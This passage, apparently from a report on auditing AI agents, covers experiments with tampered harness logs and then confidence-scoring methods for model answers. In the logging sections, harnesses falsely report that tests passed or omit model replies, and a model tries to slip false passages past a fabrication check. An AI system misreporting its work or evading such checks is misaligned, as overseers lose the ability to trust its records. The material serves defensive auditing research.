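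The language model Claude Sonnet 5 read each framework's code three times, and the majority verdict was used. It was not told which answer the researchers expected, and it had to quote a file and line for every verdict. DeepSeek V4 Pro then repeated the audit and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks. It gave the other framework partial credit, where Claude had given none.

The audit also scored nine other properties, such as whether automated tests covered the agent's main loop. Two people rechecked 33 of these scores and agreed with Claude on 26, or 79%. Dai and colleagues had set a minimum of 80% in advance, so they drew no conclusions about those properties. The sample included none of the verdicts about checkable records, so the main finding rests almost entirely on the two models' reading of the code. But anyone can recheck it, because the code is public and the verdicts cite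 specific lines.

The finding covers only what the frameworks themselves provide. A bank that uses one of them can still add an outside record.

### False logs with a valid hash chain

To test what a harness's own hash chain can prove, Dai and colleagues modified the coding assistant aider to write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the logs after aider wrote them.

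In the loan case, the harness could likewise store "no other debts" when the model had actually written "one car loan, €9,000". The auditor therefore has to check four properties separately:

| Property of the log | Meaning in the loan case | What the auditor needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Nobody edited the record after the harness wrote it | A hash chain whose latest hash an outsider holds |
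| Faithful | The stored summary is the one the model wrote | A second account of the run |
| Complete | If the officer ran the assistant twice, the log contains both summaries | A second account that covers every run |
| True | The applicant has no other debts | The loan file |

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures and hash chains cannot establish that a log is complete. Suppose a firm states that a person approved every email its agent sent. In one history, the agent sent two emails, both with approval. In another, it also sent a third without approval, and the harness left that email out of the log. The log and its signatures are identical in both histories, so an auditor who sees only the log and accepts the firm's statement in the first history must also accept it in the second, where it is false.

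The auditor may still be able to refute the statement by finding one email in the log that a complete list of approvals doesn't cover. To confirm the statement, the auditor needs an independent record that would show any email missing from the log.

### Tool calls missing from SWE-agent's logs

Logs can have gaps even when nobody interferes. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, as its developers released it. With GPT-5.5 as the model, 19 of its 28 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made.

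SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It also dropped calls that contained an argument it did not accept. Of the 412 tool calls the model sent, 37 were missing from the logs: 21 because the model had sent several at once, 14 because of the argument, and two for unknown reasons. Everything in the logs was correct, and nothing in them indicated that calls were missing.

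SWE-agent did not carry out the calls it rejected, so an auditor interested only in the agent's effects might not need a record of them. These calls matter more to an auditor who wants to know what the model tried to do. If a bank's agent tried to read another customer's file and the harness blocked the call, the bank would want a record of the attempt.

Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered logs from all the harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. The number for SWE-agent varied with the model. Their checks found such faults in 4 of 28 logs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. The checks missed four of the 19 GPT-5.5 logs with gaps. A firm that has tested its logging with one model should therefore test it again before switching to another.

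### What readers can learn from a log

The main experiment measured how much a reader can learn from a log alone. It used fourteen programming tasks. Eight reproduced faults from real systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set. Each model attempted each task twice on each harness it used, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each made 140 runs across five harnesses, and GPT-5.5 made 84 runs across three of them.

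The readers were three language models and a panel of people. A reader received the log of one run, the failing test's output from before the run, and the final code changes. The models had to list the agent's steps, name the fault in the code, judge whether someone had altered the log, and quote the passages that supported their answers. Each person did only one of these tasks, on a sample.

The table gives the results for the runs that Claude Sonnet 5 drove. A quotation counts as corroborated if it comes from something other than the agent's own words, such as tool output.

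| Reader | Named the fault | Quotations the reader called corroborated | Quotations actually corroborated | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | – | – | 37% | 10% |

The logs were clearly useful, since the models named the fault in only 3–17% of runs when they had the final code alone. But the models overrated their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points, even though the standard for corroboration was lenient. It counted tool output that the harness had filed, which a harness can also falsify. Only 16–22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness, all of it test output and code changes that the researchers had supplied.

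Before the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues predicted that Claude would again overrate its evidence, by at least 10 points. It did so by 30 points. A model that reviews agents' logs for a bank could make the same mistake. It might report good evidence that the loan assistant had checked for other debts, when the evidence was the assistant's own remark that it had.

### Detection rates and false alarms

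To test whether readers notice altered logs, Dai and colleagues copied 115 logs and removed, changed or added one message in each copy. Gemini flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the unaltered logs. Claude flagged far fewer unaltered logs but missed about half of the alterations. Human readers missed more alterations than either model.

Added messages were the easiest to notice. Claude flagged 66% of the copies with an added message and 39% of those with a missing one. DeepSeek flagged 80% and 22%, respectively.

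Even a 5% false-alarm rate is a problem when few logs have been altered. Suppose someone has altered 10 of a bank's 1,000 logs. At the rates in the table, Claude would flag about five of the altered logs and about 50 of the unaltered ones, so roughly nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong. Gemini would flag eight or nine of the altered logs, but the bank would also have to investigate more than 400 unaltered ones.

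Dai and colleagues also gave Claude and DeepSeek the false logs from the aider test and asked directly whether each was a faithful account of the run. Neither could tell when a reply was missing. Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest ones.

Claude did better with the added paragraph about passing tests, flagging it in all 14 logs. DeepSeek flagged it in 11 of 14, but this is little evidence of good judgement, because it had flagged just as many honest logs. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked Claude only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report all 14 times.

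### Comparing the log with a second account

A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, for example by running programs or changing files. Dai and colleagues recorded both. A proxy relayed traffic between the harness and the model and saved every request and reply. Other software recorded every process that started and every file that changed. These records form a ledger, which the researchers protected with a hash chain and outside timestamps.

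Software then compares the ledger with the harness's log. The omission check reports messages that appear only in the ledger, and the fabrication check reports messages that appear only in the log, including genuine messages that someone has reworded.

Suppose the loan assistant wrote two summaries, and only the earlier one mentioned the car loan. If the log contains only the later summary, the omission check reports the earlier one as missing. If the harness added a sentence the model never wrote, such as "I searched the file for other loans and found none", the fabrication check reports that sentence.

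Each log format needs its own rule for splitting the log into messages, and each rule took 15–26 lines of code. Some formats also need exemptions, because a harness may legitimately write text of its own, such as an error message. The proxy typically delayed a model call by about one millisecond.

Dai and colleagues made the comparison automatic because readers gained little from the ledger. With it, the models' success at naming the fault changed by at most about two points on the Claude-driven runs, and Claude's success fell by six points on the GPT-5.5 runs. The researchers did not test whether the ledger would help readers notice more alterations.

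The table shows how the two checks performed. The false alarms are those of the fabrication check.

| Runs | Alterations found | Unaltered logs flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, with the original log available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with each log read alone | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
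| GPT-5.5, two more harnesses, under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The Claude figures matter least because an auditor would not normally have the original log. On the DeepSeek runs, the checks found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewordings and 38 of 43 additions. They raised only one false alarm, but this makes them look better than they are, because Dai and colleagues wrote some of the exemptions after seeing these logs. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the fabrication check flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the model traffic does not contain it.

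The GPT-5.5 runs are the best evidence because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the logs existed. The omission check also correctly flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, which were SWE-agent logs with missing tool calls.

The table uses a corrected result for opencode, one of the two later harnesses along with cline. The original scoring script could not read opencode's database format properly and found only three of its eight omissions. The researchers then changed how they read the database and found all eight.

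The checks raised no false alarms in 140 logs, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 2%, although the logs came from only fourteen tasks. When the researchers compared each of 199 unaltered logs with the ledger of a different task, the fabrication check flagged every one, so the checks were not simply too lenient to flag anything.

They also asked a model to defeat the fabrication check. The model knew the rules and the ledger's contents, and tried to add one false passage to each of 100 logs. All 65 attempts with new wording failed. The other 35 repeated genuine text from the same run and passed, because the check tested only whether the text was in the ledger. A stricter version, in which each ledger message can match only one log entry, needed a small repair after the first 50 attempts and then caught all of the next 50. It also raised two false alarms among 21 unaltered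 cline logs.

### Limits of the ledger

A ledger of model traffic can't expose a harness that gives the model the same false information it writes in the log. Dai and colleagues tested this with a harness that reported failed software tests as passed, to both the model and the log, so the traffic between harness and model also contained the false result. The record of processes exposed the false result, because a program returns an exit code when it finishes, and the code showed that the test had failed. Checking this record detected the false reports in all 11 runs in which a test had failed and the harness hid it, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

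The ledger even misled one reader, Claude. In two of the runs with false test results, the agent never repaired the fault. Claude correctly judged both repairs unsuccessful from the log alone, but judged both successful after it also received the ledger.

This limit would matter more at the bank, because a loan summary has no equivalent of a software test's exit code to show that its list of debts is correct. If the harness removed the car loan from page 11 before passing the text to the model, the log and the model traffic would both contain the shortened page. The process record might show that a program had read the file successfully, but not what the page contained. To find the omission, the auditor would have to compare the recorded input with the loan file.

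The auditor also has to trust whoever runs the ledger. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could reach the outside world only through the proxy and had no permission to write the proxy's entries, but the operator of the whole system could still have rewritten the ledger. To test for this, the researchers compared the ledger with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the three-harness test. Every copy matched exactly.

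The study covered short programming tasks in a sandbox with a single operator. A bank's agent might run for hours, use services outside the bank and hand work to other agents, and nobody has yet shown that the detection rates would hold under those conditions. The problem with a single writer doesn't depend on the task, however, and a bank's harness could leave out a reply as easily as aider did.

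### Who could be the second writer in a company

A company could start with a proxy, a program that all of an agent's calls have to pass through. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes one for model and tool calls that keeps its log store and signing key where the agent's tools can't reach them. But a proxy records only the calls that reach it, so the company has to block every other route, as Dai and colleagues did in their sandbox.

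*HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to an agent's memory, and task handoffs. Each recorder numbers its entries. If entry 43 follows entry 41, the auditor knows that an entry is missing, though not what it contained. The numbering doesn't reveal activity that bypasses all five points.

Comparing an agent's log with a second record doesn't always show what the agent did. In an invented case from Zhao, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged route, the entry may have been lost from the log, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao calls that email "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender. A gateway should therefore record which program made each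 call, and give the call an identifier that also appears in the agent's log.

Zhao recommends that companies name a second writer for every kind of consequential action, and suggests that buyers of "tamper-proof logs" ask the vendor which record the agent does not write. In Zhao's proof, a gateway counts as independent if a different team runs it. That would protect the bank's managers from a false log written by the team in charge of the assistant. A borrower in a dispute with the bank has less reason to trust this arrangement, since both teams work for the bank.

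The services that an agent uses could provide evidence from outside the company. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol in which each service signs a receipt for the calls it receives, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a transparency log. If the loan assistant searched an external credit register, the register's receipt would contain hashes of the query and the answer, and the bank could not forge it. Figuera acknowledges that an agent that never calls a service produces no receipt, that a service could collude with the agent's operator, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. In the loan case, the assistant read only the bank's own file, so no outside service would have received a call.

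The model provider, by contrast, receives every call to a rented model. Amazon's invocation log for Bedrock could serve as a second record of these calls, but the bank controls the storage that holds it. A copy that stays with the provider is stronger evidence against the bank, though it may not exist for long. OpenAI keeps data from its Responses interface for at least 30 days by default. Through the older Chat Completions interface, customers can retrieve an answer only if they asked OpenAI to store it when they made the call, according to OpenAI's *Get chat completion*. When Dai and colleagues looked for copies of 584 cline and opencode calls, the provider returned only 426, all of which matched the ledger.

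Privacy settings can remove the provider's copy. Some customers have OpenAI's approval for Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI ignores any request to store a response from either interface. A bank might choose this setting to protect its applicants' data, but it would lose its best outside evidence of what its agent did.

In the loan case, the dispute arose a year after the summary, when a copy kept for only 30 days would probably be gone. The bank could retrieve the provider's copies soon after each call and have an outside party, such as its external auditor, store them or timestamp their hashes. But the bank could then leave out an inconvenient call, so the outside party should retrieve the copies itself, using the provider's list of calls.

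## Confidence scores for a whole answer

An independent record of the run can show that the loan assistant wrote "no other debts", but not that the applicant has none. A low confidence score might have warned the officer before the bank granted the loan. Most methods give one score to the whole answer, and how well they work depends on the model and the task. Methods that compare several answers to the same question give a high score to an error that the model repeats every time.

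### Four basic scores

The cheapest score is the average token log-probability. For an answer *y* of *T* tokens to a prompt *x*, it is:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The exponential of this average is the length-corrected probability introduced earlier. Suppose 69 of the loan summary's 70 tokens have a probability of 0.99, and the word "no" in "no other debts" has a probability of 0.5. The score is 0.98, compared with 0.99 if "no" also had a probability of 0.99. The low probability of the most important word in the summary therefore lowers the score by only 0.01.

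Software can get a confidence score from any model by sending back the question and answer and asking for the percentage chance that the answer is correct. In a variant called P(True), the model labels its own answer true or false, and the score is the probability of the token for "true".

Sample agreement requires asking the same question several times. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, define the score of answer *i* among *n* answers as the share of the others that agree with it:

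$$\mathrm{AC}_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[a_j \equiv a_i]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if answers *i* and *j* mean the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose the assistant describes the applicant's debts ten times. Seven answers mention no debts and three mention the car loan. Each of the seven agrees with six of the other nine and scores 0.67. Each of the three scores 0.22. Müller and colleagues report scores that also count the answer itself, which would make these 0.7 and 0.3.

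Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "no other debts" and "owes nothing elsewhere" belong together. If group *k* holds a share *p* of the answers, the entropy is:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

With natural logarithms, the seven-to-three split gives an entropy of 0.61. Ten answers with the same meaning give zero, and ten with different meanings give 2.30. If the three minority answers each named a different debt, the entropy would rise to 0.94, while the agreement score of the other seven would stay the same. Entropy is a property of the question, so an answer that mentions the car loan gets the same 0.61 as one that leaves it out.

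### What followed GPT-4's curves and semantic entropy

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared token probabilities with accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Calibration got worse after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The report did not examine how the probabilities had changed, but Müller and colleagues later did so for many other models.

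The 2024 paper on semantic entropy by Farquhar and colleagues targeted confabulations, which are only some of the errors that models make. A confabulation is a false answer that is also arbitrary, so another run may well produce a different one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a way to estimate semantic entropy with less computation. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, found that the usual fixed temperatures gave poorly calibrated scores, and that tuning this one setting helped.

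### A test on 685,000 long answers

Müller and colleagues tested which scores remain calibrated when answers contain long chains of reasoning. They used open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Mistral's models and versions of DeepSeek-R1.

Their first experiment repeated the GPT-4 test on up to 20 models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the probability of that letter served as the confidence score. Many instruction-tuned models, with the notable exception of Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. Among the models that reason before answering, gpt-oss and Magistral had the same problem. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options in their written reasoning, and their probabilities stayed more spread out.

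Müller and colleagues call this collapse "polarisation". It is worse than ordinary overconfidence because if almost every answer scores 0.99, no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones, and rescaling the scores can't restore the lost differences. The experiment does not establish which part of the training causes it.

Poorly calibrated token probabilities can still help separate correct answers from incorrect ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined 554 decisions by GPT-4.1 in a collaborative task. The token probabilities averaged 0.973, but only 53% of the decisions were correct, which gave an ECE of 0.442. The AUROC was 0.644, so the probabilities still ranked correct decisions above incorrect ones somewhat better than chance.

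In their second experiment, Müller and colleagues studied long answers from twelve models on eight question sets, five multiple-choice and three arithmetic. They took 250 questions from each set and sampled ten answers to each prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the model judged each of the four options separately. Average answer length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

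Four scores were applied to the same answers. One, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), checks whether the likely alternatives to each token would change the meaning, then multiplies the resulting confidence values together.

| Score | Typical values | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | A few high numbers | None in instruction-tuned models, slightly better in reasoning models |
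| P(True) | Often close to 1 | No meaningful relation |
| CCP | Close to 0 | No meaningful relation |
| Agreement among ten answers | Lower on harder questions | Strong |

CCP has the same problem with length as the probability of a whole sentence. Even if every token in a 2,403-token answer had a confidence of 0.999, the product would be 0.09.

The results are good evidence that sample agreement works for questions with a short final answer, but some of its success may come from the design of the tests. On the multiple-choice sets, the score applied to judgements such as "option C is wrong". Since three of the four options are wrong, a model can get many of these judgements right without knowing the correct answer. The arithmetic questions did not have this problem, and agreement worked there too.

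Loan summaries are harder to compare than numbers. Two summaries that differ only in the debts they report have different meanings as a whole, so a strict comparison would count them as complete disagreement. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that grouping becomes difficult for open-ended answers. Taking ten samples also requires ten calls to the model, so for a loan file of 21,400 tokens, the bank would send 214,000 tokens to score one summary.

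### Newer models give better percentages

Müller and colleagues advise against using a model's stated confidence percentages without further validation. That advice fits the models they tested, but *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports much better percentages from newer models. Each table cell gives the AUROC, then the ECE.

| Model | Stated percentage | Agreement among ten answers | Semantic entropy | P(True) |
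|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.785 / 0.117 | 0.810 / 0.075 | 0.790 / 0.072 | 0.697 / 0.201 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.809 / 0.076 | 0.734 / 0.086 | 0.727 / 0.088 | – |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.814 / 0.087 | 0.786 / 0.092 | 0.776 / 0.092 | 0.705 / 0.124 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 / 0.025 | 0.749 / 0.090 | 0.735 / 0.091 | – |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the oldest of the three closed models, was the only model for which agreement was better than the stated percentage on both measures. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stated percentage was far better on both. A bank using a recent model should therefore test the percentage first, since it requires one short question instead of ten full answers.

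### Errors that recur in every sample

If the scanning software lost page 11 of the loan file, all ten summaries will probably leave out the car loan. The summaries then all agree, so semantic entropy is zero even though the statement about debts is false.

Models can also repeat the same wrong answer on ordinary test questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed results from 53 participants in a graduate course, who put each question to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times. On GPQA, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

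The participants had not logged which version of each model answered, so Ding repeated the test on 48 questions with dated versions. Both models got 48% of the questions right. The larger model's answers to the same question again agreed with each other more, at 89% on average compared with 82% for the smaller model.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, so the model had been favouring certain positions. Müller and colleagues avoided this bias by presenting the options separately, which may partly explain why agreement worked so much better in their test.

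Written reasoning makes errors rarer but more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning, using the same weights. On a set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the larger model were identical rose from 30% without reasoning to 49% with it. It rose in all ten comparisons across five sets of questions. The average share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%.

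Althoubi also cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues that measured how much shared errors weaken semantic entropy. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for errors that appeared in all 15 samples.

An answer with a high token probability can still be false. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), agreement barely separated true answers from false ones among those with a probability of at least 0.95. The AUROC was 0.535 for a Mistral model and 0.516 for a Qwen model, where 0.5 is chance. The small amount of probability left on other tokens was more informative, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732, but using it requires access to the model's full probabilities.

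The bank could ask a second company's model instead of repeating the question to the first. This would help with errors that only one model makes, but Ding found signs that GPT and Claude models give some of the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. And if both models receive a file without page 11, neither can report the car loan.

### How well current models judge their own answers

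*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports the test closest to the loan case. Six models answered each of 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents three times, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every answer.

When GPT-5.6 Sol received only the relevant documents, it gave all 123 of its answers a confidence score of at least 90. Of these answers, 21 were wrong, and a bank whose officers checked only answers scored below 90 would have missed all 21.

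Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. The same rule would have sent 26 of its 123 answers to an officer, including 8 of its 13 errors. But its scores between 80 and 89 were too high, since only 13 of the 20 answers in that range were right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, the accuracy of answers that Fable 5 scored 90 or above fell from 95% to 89%.

The grading program sometimes rejected a correct answer because of its format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the models were probably a little more accurate than measured, and GPT-5.6 Sol a little less overconfident. Sánchez warns that the exact share of confident errors depends on the grading, but these errors remained common under every method tried.

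Two other studies collected confidence estimates on much stranger tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then try to settle them. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked models to name a text's author without a list of candidates.

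| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Finance questions, relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Finance questions, relevant documents only | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Naming an author | 17.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Naming an author | 23.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Naming an author | 22.3% | 14.8% |
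| GPT-6.1 Sol | Naming an author | 13.9% | 10.9% |

Fable 5.2 was the only underconfident model in the table. When it gave a confidence of 25% or more, it named the right author 87% of the time. The conjectures make GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra look worse than a random set of problems might, because choosing problems by their estimated chance of success tends to select overestimates. Its ECE was 0.513, but its AUROC of 0.714 means that its confidence scores still somewhat separated easier conjectures from harder ones.

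GPT-6 Sol was also overconfident on medical questions. According to *Jev in Medicine* (2026), it gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 180 of its 237 wrong answers. Jev, a model that produces probabilities directly, did so for only 48 of its 346. But both models were about 94% accurate on the half of their answers they were most confident in, so Jev's lower confidence in its wrong answers did not let a user safely accept more answers.

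A bank might also ask one model to check another's summary. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models on this kind of checking. GPT-6 Sol's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 16 percentage points, and GPT-6 Luna's by 18. Across the main group of models, the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model explained 15%. A bank therefore can't assume that a model that is well calibrated on medical or mathematical questions will be well calibrated on loan files.

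On some tasks, the percentage is almost no help in judging whether a single answer is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to guess an author's age. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was −0.14, so the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

Newer models don't always score better either. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Brier score of 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the study, had the worst score, at 0.367. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation.

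One explanation is that a model may have information about its likely accuracy but not use it to produce the percentage. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one pattern in models' internal activity that tracked accuracy well and another, almost unrelated, that governed the stated confidence. Adjusting the second pattern to match the first improved calibration, but this requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have.

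### What commercial services return

A bank that rents a model can always ask it for a percentage confidence or repeat the question. It can use token probabilities only if the provider returns them. In 2025, OpenAI's Chat Completions interface could return them, with up to 20 alternatives for each token, for ordinary chat models but not for reasoning models. Google's Vertex AI had a similar option for some Gemini models, and Anthropic's interface for Claude had none. A bank without token probabilities can still compute semantic entropy, because the version given above needs only the text of the answers.

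The bank could also run the finished summary through an open-weight model and use that model's token probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty about the text. The score may be misleading if the second model differs in knowledge or style from the one that wrote the summary.

Cloud companies also sell grounding scores, which measure how well a supplied document supports an answer. In 2025, Amazon Bedrock's guardrails could score an answer separately on its support in the source and its relevance to the question, and block it if either score was below the customer's threshold. Google's grounding check returned a support score from 0 to 1, roughly the share of the answer's claims that the supplied facts supported. Microsoft's groundedness detection, in Azure AI Content Safety, reported the share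 of the text that lacked support and marked the unsupported passages.

These scores suit the loan assistant better than general measures of confidence do, because its job is to summarise a document. If the text supplied to the check includes page 11, the check has a good chance of flagging "no other debts". But the score only measures whether the summary agrees with the supplied text. If page 11 is missing and the applicant wrote "no other debts" on the application form, the false summary can get a top score because it agrees with everything in the supplied text.

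### One score for four statements

Even a perfectly calibrated score for the whole summary would be too coarse for the officer. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.98 for the statement about salary, 0.97 for the employer, 0.95 for the requested loan and 0.60 for the debts. There are two obvious ways to combine them:

$$\frac{0.98 + 0.97 + 0.95 + 0.60}{4} = 0.875$$

$$0.98 \times 0.97 \times 0.95 \times 0.60 \approx 0.54$$

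The mean, 0.875, is the share of statements that the officer can expect to be correct. The product, 0.54, is the chance that the whole summary is correct if the errors are independent. They may not be, since one badly scanned page can affect several statements. Dependence makes little difference here, because the chance can't be higher than 0.60, the probability of the weakest statement, or lower than 0.50, since the four chances of error add up to 0.50.

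The officer cannot tell from either figure that the debts need checking. Four statements with a probability of 0.858 each would also have a 0.54 chance of all being correct, but the officer would then have no reason to check any particular one first. For a report with 40 statements, each with a probability of 0.98, the product is only 0.45, although every statement is very likely to be correct.

If the officer had a separate probability for each statement, they would check the debts first. Checking that statement, and correcting it if necessary, would raise the chance that the whole summary is right from 0.54 to 0.90. Doing the same for the salary would raise it only to 0.55.

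## Confidence scores for each claim in a long answer

A simple way to score the four statements separately is to generate the loan summary several more times and count how many of the new versions support each statement. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues at CVS Health, 2026) compared this method with more elaborate ones and found that it did about as well as the best of them. Deleting low-scoring claims made answers much more accurate, but in the reported example, the deletions removed more true claims than false ones.

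### Splitting, scoring and combining

The method first uses a language model to split the answer into claims, each containing one fact. Software then scores each claim. If the user also wants a score for the whole answer, a third stage combines the claim scores.

To score a claim *s*, the software puts the original question to the model *m* more times and compares the claim with each new answer *y*:

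$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_e(y_j, s)$$

The term in the sum is the probability that answer *j* implies the claim. A small model trained to judge whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither estimates this probability. Bouchard and colleagues call the resulting score claim-response entailment. When the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the score is roughly the share of new answers that support the claim.

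Suppose the loan assistant writes ten new summaries:

| Claim in the original summary | Summaries that support it | Summaries that contradict it | Summaries that omit it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns €5,200 a month | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Same employer since 2019 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| No other debts | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Wants €240,000 over 25 years | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

An officer with time to check only one claim would now check the one about debts. The score treats a summary that omits a claim the same as one that contradicts it. A variant that counts only contradictions against a claim would give the debts claim 0.7 and the employer claim 1.0. In the study, the plain entailment score separated true from false claims better than this variant for every model and question set.

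The average of the four scores is 0.825 and the minimum is 0.5. Averaging worked best in the study. Using the minimum instead weakened the correlation between the combined score and the share of correct claims by 0.10–0.17, but Bouchard and colleagues suggest the minimum for high-risk uses, where any doubtful claim matters.

The method scores only claims in the original answer, so the table has no row for the car loan, even though three of the new summaries mention it.

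### The graph-based method of 2024

An earlier method does score such claims. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, split several of the sampled answers as well, merged duplicate claims and drew a line between each answer and every claim it supports. Counting the lines that meet at a claim gives the simple score again. Their best alternative, closeness centrality, measures how few steps along the lines separate a claim from everything else in the graph. For *m* answers and *n* claims, one version of the formula is:

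$$C(s) = \frac{m + 2(n-1)}{\sum_{v \neq s} \mathrm{dist}(s,v)}$$

For example, suppose three summaries all give the salary, two of them add "no other debts" and the third adds the car loan. The salary is one step from each summary and two from each of the other claims, so its distances add up to 7 and its score is 7/7, or 1. The distances for "no other debts" add up to 11, for a score of 7/11, or 0.64, and those for the car loan add up to 13, for a score of 7/13, or 0.54. The simple scores would be 1, 0.67 and 0.33. Both methods give the false claim about debts a higher score than the true claim about the car loan, because more summaries contain it.

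On biographies, Jiang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.84–0.90 for closeness and 0.80–0.85 for the simple count. Closeness had almost no advantage in the 2026 comparison. This may be because a count over five answers can take only six values, so many claims tie, whereas an average of probabilities rarely produces ties.

### Results for five models

Bouchard and colleagues put 900 questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model gave an original answer and ten more samples for each question. Five hundred of the questions asked for a biography. The researchers wrote the other 400, which asked for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Answers contained 22–32 claims on average, depending on the model and question set, and 65–79% of the claims were correct.

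The table gives the range across the five models. The third method turns each claim into a question, has the model answer it several times and checks whether the answers contradict each other.

| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | ECE, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.10–0.17 |
| Closeness in the graph | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.09–0.21 |
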